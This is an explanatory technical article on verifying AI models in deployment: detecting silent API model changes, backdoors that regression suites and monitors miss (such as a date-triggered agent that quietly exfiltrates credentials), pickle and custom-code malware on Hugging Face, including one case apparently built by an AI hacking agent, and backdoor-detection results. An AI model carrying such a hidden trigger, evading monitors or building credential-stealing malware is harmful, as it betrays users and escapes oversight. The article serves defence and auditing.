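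A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse on some questions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 benchmark questions 50 times each. Some upgrades raised the average score by up to 7.3 percentage points, but in such comparisons the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3 percent of the questions. A support team could therefore adopt an upgrade with a better average score and get worse answers about refunds.

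The team can't easily predict which questions the model will answer worse after an update, so it is safer to run them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs, such as low confidence from the new model, and found that the best sign depended on the task and the update.

Judging every question separately has the opposite problem, since one wrong answer may be due to chance. *CASPER* (2026) therefore groups related test cases into slices, such as all the questions about late deliveries, and looks for slices that get worse. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for text classifiers, alters the test inputs in defined ways and compares how two versions respond. In a small pilot, it flagged 16 regressions across three updates, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Quantization caused only one of the 16.

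### Setting the thresholds

The team also has to decide how far a score can fall before the gate blocks the update. The team can measure how much the score normally varies by running the suite several times on the old model. Suppose it does this 20 times and blocks any new model that scores below all 20 runs. If nothing has changed, the new run is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 21, or about 5 percent.

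That false alarm rate is too high if the suite has many scores. With ten independent scores, an unchanged model would raise at least one false alarm about 39 percent of the time. The team can fix this by running the new model a second time and blocking it only if the same score falls below all the old runs both times. An unchanged model has a 1 in 231 chance of being blocked on any one score, or at most about a 4 percent chance across ten scores.

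Users of an API should record these runs before they need them, because the provider may retire the old version.

### Why identical weights give different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and usually picks the next token at random according to them:

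```
P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature close to zero, the software nearly always picks the token with the highest logit.

Even at temperature zero, the answers can differ. Computers round numbers after each step of a sum, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different result. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the calculation. Successive requests may also reach different GPUs. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared the same open models in five inference engines (the programs that run a model) and found that changing the engine alone was enough to change the output.

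If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several API services at temperature zero and ran the same open models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, so a check that compares two answers character by character would raise alarms constantly.

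### Change detection as a two-sample test

The team can collect many answers on two occasions and use a two-sample test to check whether the same process could have produced both sets. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. The test computes a distance between the two sets, then a p-value, which is the probability that a distance at least that large would arise by chance if the null hypothesis were true. A team that accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate would report a change whenever the p-value is below 0.05.

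A permutation test finds the p-value by pooling the two sets, splitting the pool at random into two new sets and measuring the distance again. If nothing has changed, the original distance should be similar to the distances from random splits.

### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues apply this test to logprobs. A logprob is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a possible next token, so a logprob of −0.51 means a probability of about 60 percent. Some APIs return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. These numbers contain much more information than the one token the model picks.

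The method sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token of output. It repeats the request N times on each occasion and averages each token's logprob over the N responses. If a token is missing from one response's list, the method uses the lowest logprob on that list, because the true value can't be higher. The distance S is the average absolute difference between the old and new averages:

```
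S = (1 / number of tokens) × sum over tokens of |old average − new average|
```

Here is an invented example with two tokens and three responses on each occasion:

| Response | Old, token A | Old, token B | New, token A | New, token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.40 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.36 | −0.58 | −1.24 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −1.38 | −0.62 | −1.22 |
| Average | −0.51 | −1.38 | −0.60 | −1.22 |

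The averages differ by 0.09 for token A and 0.16 for token B, so the distance S is 0.125. There are 20 ways to divide six responses into a first and second group of three. Only the original division and the same division with the groups swapped give a distance as large as 0.125, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

The old and new values don't overlap at all, yet the test can't report a change at the 5 percent level, because three responses per side are too few. With ten per side there are 184,756 divisions, and the same clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001. A program doesn't need to try them all, since a few thousand random ones give a good estimate:

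```python
import numpy as np

def logprob_test(old, new, rounds=10_000, seed=0):
    # one row per response, one column per token
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    pooled, n = np.vstack([old, new]), len(old)

    def distance(rows):
        return np.abs(rows[:n].mean(axis=0) - rows[n:].mean(axis=0)).mean()

    observed = distance(pooled)
    hits = sum(distance(rng.permutation(pooled)) >= observed - 1e-12
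               for _ in range(rounds))
    return observed, hits / rounds
```

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 290 in all. They fine-tuned some versions for 1 to 512 steps, either fully or with LoRA. In others they set some weights to zero (pruning) or added random noise. They compared logprob tracking with asking the model 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark and with model equality testing, which compares longer answers.

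| | Logprob tracking | Algebra questions | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.670 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.864–0.958 | 0.802–0.944 | 0.612–0.731 |
| Cost per year | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

AUC here measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones. The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in overall accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. The costs assume one request per prompt each hour at GPT-4.1 prices. A team that wanted ten fresh responses every hour would still pay only about $1.40 a year for logprob tracking.

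Logprob tracking did best on small changes. It reliably detected pruning that removed one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions did so only when pruning removed one in 16, and model equality testing only when it removed half. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning. Longer prompts raised its AUC by only about 0.01.

### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints (each one model from one provider) every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with those of the day before, and reported a change only when the distance between them was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

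| Provider | Changes found | Endpoints watched | Endpoint-years of monitoring | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
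| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All providers | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

At this rate, a team that relied on three endpoints would see two or three changes a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. The figures for individual providers are rough, since several rest on one or two changes. The test found no changes at OpenAI, but its strict threshold would miss small shifts.

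The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed what had happened. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case on Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a change to the tokenizer. In general, the method can't distinguish new weights from new software or hardware. An alarm should therefore start the regression suite, which can show whether the change matters to the product.

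The main limitation is access to logprobs. When the researchers sent test requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered (23 percent) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

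All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. After one training step on the smallest model, LoRA had moved the weights about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning. But the benchmark used the same very low learning rate for both, and people usually train adapters at a much higher rate, so real adapters may be easier to detect. An attacker who wants to hide a backdoor, though, has a reason to keep the change small.

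### When the API returns only text

According to Cai and colleagues' survey of providers in March 2025, Claude is among the models that don't return logprobs. Later that year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as a reason to develop tests that need only text.

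The best-known such test is model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed. It collects answers from the API and from a reference, which can be the public weights or the same API at an earlier date. It then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. The distance combines three averages:

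```
distance = similarity within the old answers
         + similarity within the new answers
         − 2 × similarity between old and new answers
```

If two old answers, or two new ones, match in 20 positions on average, but an old and a new answer match in only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If nothing has changed, all three averages should be about the same and the distance should be close to zero.

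With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4 percent. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues also ran it on 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. It flagged 11, far more than the one or two false alarms expected at the 5 percent level. Some endpoints were further from Meta's published weights than a different model would have been.

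A flagged endpoint may be no worse than the reference. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test that compares which tools a model chooses instead of the words it writes. Of nine endpoints, model equality testing accepted one as matching the reference, while the AgentProv test accepted seven. Some providers had added hidden system prompts, which changed the wording more than the choice of tools. For an assistant that mostly looks up orders and issues refunds, the choice of tools may matter more than the wording.

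*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of the text that models generate, such as sentiment and variety of words. This method distinguished several older OpenAI models, but they were quite different from one another, and a small update would be harder to detect.

Chauvin and colleagues published a much cheaper test, B3IT, in February 2026. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are tied for the highest score. If a small update raises one tied token's logit by 0.01, that token's probability at temperature 1 rises from 50 percent to only 50.25 percent, a change that would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995 percent. The paper proves that this sensitivity grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, as long as the top tokens are tied. Exact ties are common in practice because of rounding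 and random variation between requests, though in theory they should be almost impossible.

B3IT finds these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later asks for three more answers to each. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. The probability of it doing so on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000, so if that happens, the model has probably changed.

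On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, cost $67 and reached 0.88. The search found border inputs on 78 percent of 131 fairly cheap endpoints. In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

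### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can also save money by answering one request in ten with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026), a company preprint, describes a test for this partial substitution. The test needs the public weights of the model the provider claims to serve, so it doesn't work for closed models such as GPT or Claude.

The auditor sends ordinary prompts and runs the claimed model locally to measure how surprising it finds each answer. A token's surprisal is its logprob with the sign reversed. The test compares the surprisal of the whole answer with the amount the model would expect:

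```
z = sum over tokens of (surprisal − expected surprisal)
    / square root of the sum of the variances
```

Honest providers differ in temperature and other settings, which makes all their answers somewhat more or less surprising. API-TAIL corrects for this by choosing the temperature that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers with a z score above 3. The threshold for this count comes from local runs with 16 to 19 legitimate settings, and in the main tests it was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

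On 26 real endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. To test detection, they mixed real answers from cheaper models with local answers from the claimed one. These are some of the results for 200 requests with 10 percent substitution:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
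| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

The median over all 16 combinations was 99 percent, and an audit cost less than 16 cents and took a few minutes on a GPU. But the test can almost completely fail to detect the model's predecessor. In the third row, doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help with long answers. In at least 79 percent of audits, the test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, so an alarm isn't proof of cheating. The company designed both the test and the comparison with rival methods, and outside researchers haven't yet repeated the results.

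### What an outside audit can establish

Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software test available to users works reliably against a provider determined to deceive them. Text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling a quantized model from the original. Model equality testing lost its power when the provider mixed in answers from the right model. Logprobs gave the strongest evidence, but providers can stop returning them.

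API-TAIL has since weakened the point about mixing, at least for open models. The harder problem is a provider that recognises audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" is easy to recognise, and so is a border input repeated every day. API-TAIL uses ordinary prompts, which are harder to pick out. Most providers probably have no such scheme, so cheap tests are good enough to detect their unannounced updates. A pass is weaker evidence than a detected change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested unofficial API services, warns that model equality testing covers only the prompts in the sample and doesn't certify that a provider serves the right model.

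Trusted hardware could provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove to an outsider which software and weights it has loaded. Customers could compare that proof with the hashes in a manifest. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU and found that using a trusted execution environment reduced the server's tokens per second by 3 percent when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15 percent when it handled a single request. Customers would have to trust the hardware maker instead of the provider, and the provider would have to offer the service.

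### Backdoors that the suite never triggers

Even if the team tests exactly the model it uses, a regression suite covers only the situations in its prompts. In *SilentCall* (September 2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues showed how much such a suite can miss. They trained models that work as agents, using tools on a person's computer. The agents normally did what users asked, but when the date in the system message reached a chosen year, they also made a second tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. This happened on at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests, and in the main test the agents' replies never mentioned it.

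On 18 standard benchmarks, backdoored versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored between 0.1 points lower and 0.6 points higher on average than the original. Backdoored versions of a smaller model dropped about 6 points, but a clean model with the same kind of fine-tuning scored much the same, so the drop wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

A frozen suite is especially likely to miss this trigger, because the team usually freezes the system message along with the questions. If that message contains last year's date, the suite will test the model under last year's conditions every night. The team should run some prompts with different dates, regions, account types and sets of tools, and check the agent's actual tool calls instead of its description of them. This would catch simple triggers, but nobody can try every condition. Trigger reconstruction can sometimes find the trigger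 from the model itself, but a team that uses the model through an API can't run it.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to detect the attack without knowing the trigger:

| Method | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The agent's tool calls and the conversation | Caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| High-temperature probing | The weights and a way to recognise a bad call | The call appeared on 2–4% of ordinary prompts at temperature 2, and never in the clean model |
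| Weight audit | The base model and a clean model with the same training recipe | The largest change in any tensor was 2.2 times that of the clean model for the smaller size and 1.5 times for the larger |
| Alignment benchmarks | A benchmark suite and the same clean model | Didn't separate backdoored models from clean ones |

High-temperature probing is easy to add to a pipeline for downloaded models. At temperature 2, the model picks unlikely tokens more often, and the hidden call sometimes appears without its trigger. If it appears on 2 percent of prompts, 150 prompts give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The researchers recognised the call because they had planted it. Someone testing a support assistant with a short list of permitted tools and addresses could instead treat any call outside the list as a failure. This is harder for a coding agent that can run any command.

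The runtime monitor checks each call before it runs, so it also works for models behind an API. A small classifier examines every call in 4 milliseconds and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. Both the full monitor and the classifier alone caught every malicious call, but the classifier alone also flagged 16 percent of legitimate ones. Even with the second step, the monitor would raise about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls. The malicious calls all used the same command, repeated in thousands of conversations, so a differently worded command might get past the monitor. The tests also covered only one trigger and one family of models.

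## Should pipelines scan files that can run code, or refuse them?

Testing a downloaded model's behaviour requires loading it. If the weights are in a pickle file, loading them can run an attacker's code before the first test starts. To reduce this risk, a pipeline can either scan each pickle file before loading it and load only those that look clean, or refuse the format.

Supporters of scanning argue that too many useful models are distributed as pickle files for a ban to be realistic, and that scanners improve each time somebody reports an attack they missed. Opponents answer that nobody can list every dangerous function in Python. They want pipelines to require formats that hold only data, such as safetensors, or to open pickles with a restricted loader, which lets a file use only approved functions.

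### How much of the hub still depends on pickle

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month from January 2023 to March 2025. Of the 16,661 repositories at the end of that period, 44.9 percent contained at least one pickle model. About 21 percent offered their models only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Users downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month, and that number was still rising.

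The 21 percent is a better measure than the 44.9 percent of how much a ban would disrupt teams. Many of the repositories in the larger figure also offer safetensors, and their maintainers keep the old pickle for people with older software. A team that uses one of these repositories can refuse the pickle and lose nothing.

Language models are further along than other models in the move to safetensors. Kellas and colleagues note that Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released in that format. People who fine-tune such models often upload a pickle file of their training settings as well, but the support assistant doesn't need that file, so its nightly job can skip it.

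Elsewhere, people still use pickle partly out of habit. The security company ReversingLabs blames developers who put productivity and simplicity ahead of security. Kellas and colleagues also mention that converting a model to another format can cause compatibility problems.

### What scanners miss

A scanner's list of dangerous functions will probably always be incomplete. A pickle can import anything installed on the machine that loads it, and a machine-learning server may have hundreds of Python packages. The scanner's developers don't know which packages those are, and new releases keep adding functions.

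Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on 84 malicious models, and it missed nine. Five used functions that weren't on its denylist. Three fetched the rest of the attack only when they ran, so it wasn't in the files for a static scan to find. ModelScan stopped reading the last one too early.

Hugging Face's scanning has had misses too. ReversingLabs found two models there that contained malicious code but had no "unsafe" mark.

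Scanners also fail in different ways. One controlled comparison tested whether static analysis could certify outside models before they enter a company's internal registry. It ran pickletools, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan on clean files and files with injected code, across three common ways of saving a model. The tools could detect injected code, but some flagged too many harmless models and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. The comparison concluded that a gate that relies on a single tool to pass or fail models is brittle.

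People who favour scanning can reply that these faults get fixed. Hugging Face, for example, added rules for the Keras attack of early 2025. A team can also run several scanners, so an attacker has to get past all of them.

But a detection rule released next month doesn't protect a server that loaded the file tonight. Using more scanners also produces more false alarms, as Ali and Case found when they ran four together.

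A scan also helps only if someone acts on the result. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* points out that users could still download models that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe.

Still, ModelScan caught 75 of the 84 malicious models, and a scan takes seconds, so teams have good reason to scan every pickle they must use. But that doesn't justify loading a pickle when the same model is available in a format that can't run code.

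### Accepting only data

A safetensors file contains no instructions, so a scanner has no code to recognise or miss. The loader's layout checks also reject a pickle renamed to end in .safetensors, because its first bytes don't describe a valid header. According to Kellas and colleagues, independent security audits have examined the format. The loader can still have bugs, but an attacker would have to find one, whereas pickle runs code by design.

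A pipeline can enforce the policy in two places:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

path = snapshot_download(
    "org/model", revision=COMMIT,
    allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json", "*.jinja", "tokenizer.model"],
)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    path, use_safetensors=True, trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

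The first call downloads only the listed file types, so pickles and Python scripts never reach the build. The second raises an error if there are no safetensors weights or if the model needs custom code. The `use_safetensors` argument is worth setting even for a repository that already has safetensors. Without it, if an upstream commit deletes the safetensors file, transformers could fall back to a pickle, the more dangerous format, without an error.

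GGUF files don't run code from their weights either, but a team that accepts them still has to check the chat template and the space after the last tensor, where Düzgün found the trojan.

The same idea works for Keras. JFrog explains that the transformers library accepts only weights from TensorFlow and Keras models and ignores the stored layers, so a malicious Lambda layer never runs. The layer does run if a user loads the same file with Keras's own loading function.

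If a model exists only as pickle, the team can convert it once and use the converted copy from then on:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("pytorch_model.bin", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
weights = {name: t.contiguous().clone() for name, t in weights.items()}
save_file(weights, "model.safetensors", metadata={"format": "pt"})
```

This works when the pickle is a plain list of named tensors. Some pickles store a whole Python object, including references to the classes that define the model. These are harder to convert because somebody has to build the model from its source code first and then copy the weights in. In either case, the team should do the conversion on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys, then check that the converted model gives the same outputs as the original.

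### PyTorch's restricted loader

The conversion script opens the pickle with `weights_only=True`, which turns on PyTorch's restricted loader. This loader allows only a short list of functions that ordinary PyTorch models need, and it stops with an error if the pickle refers to anything else. A function that nobody has thought about is therefore blocked by default, whereas a scanner would let it through.

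PyTorch has used this setting by default since version 2.6, so many teams use it without having chosen it. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of those 1,426 (15.4 percent), at least one model needed a function that the setting blocks. Many of the 36 blocked functions came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and transformers.

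If that share holds for less popular repositories too, about 3 percent of the repositories in the wider survey (15.4 percent of 21 percent) are pickle-only and contain a model that the default loader rejects. Such a small share would weaken the claim that pickle is too common to refuse. But the 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, so many people are affected.

PyTorch lets users add functions to the allowed list but leaves them to judge whether those functions are safe. Library developers sometimes turn the protection off instead. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its models need functions that aren't on the list. One of these models, which finds names in English text, has more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to read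 its instructions and Flair's source code, which few users would do.

A team may therefore believe it has restricted loading when one of its libraries has turned the restriction off. Searching the team's own code for `weights_only=False` won't find this, because the setting is in the library. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` makes PyTorch's loading function use the restricted loader regardless of the library's setting. Flair's models will then fail to load, but the team will at least know it has to decide whether to allow them.

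### A separate list for each library

PickleBall, a tool from Kellas and colleagues, aims to let models like flair's load safely. PyTorch uses one allowlist for all libraries, while PickleBall builds a separate one for each library by analyzing its source code. This approach assumes that the team trusts the library and distrusts only the model file.

Suppose a library defines a class called `Model` with one attribute, `weights`, which is a `Tensor`. The library rebuilds a `Tensor` by calling a function named `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall starts by adding `Model` to the list of things a pickle may import. It then checks the types of the attributes and finds `Tensor`, so it adds `read_weights_to_tensor` to the imports and also to a second, shorter list of functions that a pickle may call. It continues until there are no new types to check. Nothing in this library needs the function that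 runs shell commands, so a pickle that tries to use it gets an error.

Python makes this analysis imprecise because a program can attach new attributes to an object at any time. To handle some of the gaps, PickleBall replaces any import that isn't on the list with an inert placeholder that raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Twelve flair models contained leftover training information that PickleBall hadn't predicted, but they still loaded because they never use it to answer.

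Building the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a team has to repeat it only when the library changes. PickleBall increased model loading time by a median of 1.75 percent.

Kellas and colleagues compared it with three other tools on the 84 malicious models and 252 popular harmless ones from 16 libraries:

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed | Harmless models stopped |
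|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist, without loading the file | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| Casey and colleagues' tracer | Denylist of system calls during loading | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only | One allowlist for all libraries | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The tracer missed nearly half of the attacks because it checks for only four system calls and ignores programs that just read or write files.

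The last column mixes two kinds of failure. If a scanner flags a harmless model, someone can review it and let it through, but if a loader rejects one, the team can't use it until they extend the list or convert the file.

PyTorch rejected all 95 models from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote (for speech) and two versions of YOLO (for recognising objects in images). It loaded every model from the other twelve. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 but rejected two speech models that PyTorch accepted. It loaded 17 of the 18 flair models but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, mostly because YOLO models refer to the same code by inconsistent names. For a team that recognises objects in photographs, PickleBall would load a much smaller share of models than its overall 79.8 percent.

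The zeros in the table also need caution because two scanning projects had found 82 of the 84 malicious models. The test therefore can't show how the loaders would handle attacks that no scanner has recognised. Even if the sample were representative, zero misses out of 84 would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 3.5 percent. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested ten scanners and found substantial evasion. It reports that PyTorch's weights-only loading was also affected.

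For most libraries, PickleBall's lists let a pickle call 61 functions, although the models used only two. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into an attack, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no case. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

So a restricted loader is clearly better than a scanner at stopping the attacks people have found so far, but it doesn't make an unknown pickle safe. A team that has to load one should run the scanner first, since that takes almost no time or compute, and then use the restricted loader inside an isolated environment. None of this should be necessary for the support assistant, because its model comes in safetensors format.

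### Code outside the weights

Refusing pickle files removes one way for code to get in, but a repository can hold other files that run code. Two cases from 2026 didn't depend on the weights.

The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository of May 2026 relied on users following its README and running `loader.py`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attackers disguised this script. It first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. The function that fetched the attackers' command was named as if it verified a checksum, and the script showed no error if anything failed.

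The repository's 244,000 downloads looked doubtful, and so did its 667 likes, since 657 of them came from accounts with names that looked automatically generated. A popularity threshold in the pipeline would have let the fake Privacy Filter through. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script under another account. All six were uploaded on 24 April, and most were named after well-known language models.

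This attack depended on a person following the README. The nightly job wouldn't have run `loader.py`, and the list of permitted file types would have stopped the job from downloading it. The danger is greater for an engineer who tries out a new model on a laptop that holds the company's passwords. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to treat the whole machine as compromised and reinstall the operating system before logging in to anything.

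Custom model code is a more direct threat to a pipeline because it can run without anyone following instructions. If the team has set `trust_remote_code=True`, transformers runs that code before it reads any weights.

An attacker used this in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation, which concluded with high confidence that an AI hacking agent called ARTEX built and uploaded the models. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

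The agent's first model, presented as a tuned version of Llama 3.2, could run its hidden code in three ways, through two pickle files, the chat template or custom Python files. PyTorch's default loader blocks the pickles, and transformers renders templates in a restricted environment that blocks the template code. Neither protects a user who has set `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets the custom Python files run. The code steals passwords and access keys from the machine it runs on. It first ran on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload, and published the agent's API key and database password, which is how JFrog learned so much about the agent.

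Five hours later the same account uploaded `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had custom code but no weights. The repository contained no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of real victims.

Accepting only safetensors weights wouldn't have stopped this model if the pipeline still allowed custom code, because the attack finishes before the loader detects that the weights are missing. Comparing expected and actual file sizes would have caught it, but the attacker could get around that check by copying a real model's weights into the repository.

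Pipelines therefore need a rule for custom code as well as one for weights. The safest rule is to leave `trust_remote_code` off and wait until the transformers library supports the model's architecture. This excludes some good models, at least for a while. A team that can't wait can read the model's Python files, copy them into its own repository and load them from there. Any upstream change to those files then has to pass the team's usual code review. This takes work, but most models need only a few such files.

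### What evidence would settle the dispute

Better tests of scanners would help most. Kellas and colleagues took nearly all their malicious models from scanning projects, which favours attacks that are easy to find. A fairer test would freeze each scanner's version on a certain date and use only attacks that appeared afterwards, including some from investigations of real break-ins and some written by independent testers. It would report false alarms on ordinary models as well as missed attacks. If the best scanners missed only one new attack in a thousand, few teams would have reason to spend months converting old models, but if they missed about one in ten, scanning alone would be hard to defend.

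The amount of work needed for conversion is just as uncertain. The figures from Hugging Face cover popular public models, while a company may have years of its own models saved as whole Python objects, with training code that has since changed or disappeared. Each team can measure what share of its old models need special treatment by trying to load them all with `weights_only=True` in an isolated environment and counting the failures. At the rate Kellas and colleagues found in public repositories, a company with 40 old pickle models would have about six failures. It could convert the other 34 with a short script and allow pickle only for those six, each with a named owner and a replacement date.

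## Does a clean weight scan show that a model is safe?

A pipeline that accepts only safetensors files and refuses custom code leaves an attacker few ways to run a program on the build server. The weights can still hold a backdoor, so the team has to decide how much to trust a scan that finds none. Some researchers think these scans can become reliable enough to gate deployment, while others think they can only lower the risk, because an attacker who knows how a scanner works can build a backdoor that gets past it.

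Both sides can find support in TrojAI, a research programme that ran blind tests of backdoor detectors for several years. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The programme calls a backdoor a "trojan".

### Testing detectors on hidden models

The US standards institute NIST trained clean and backdoored models for each round of TrojAI and split them into three sets. It published the training set and kept the test and holdout sets private. Research teams sent their detectors to NIST in containers, and NIST ran them on virtual machines with no network connection, so the detectors couldn't send any data out.

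Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could have tuned a detector by trial and error to raise its test score. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. In later rounds, it also published fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, to make the test more realistic.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis computes statistics from a model's weights and gives them to a classifier trained on clean and poisoned models. Trigger inversion, also called trigger reconstruction, works backwards from the model to find an input that makes it misbehave. These are the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in four rounds that used both (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

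| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two object-detection rounds help explain when weight analysis works. The 2022 round used one dataset and two model designs, so the suspect models closely resembled the classifier's training examples. The 2023 round mixed datasets and designs, and weight analysis did much worse. A deploying team's situation is usually more like the 2023 round, since the team has few labelled examples of backdoored models.

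Weight analysis also tended to work less well on larger models. In a small model, an attacker has to change individual weights a lot to make the backdoor work. A large model has more spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to the same effect while each looks like ordinary variation. A larger model also gives the classifier more features, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid learning coincidences. Reese and colleagues caution that the models they compared differed in design as well as size, and some designs reveal backdoors more clearly than others.

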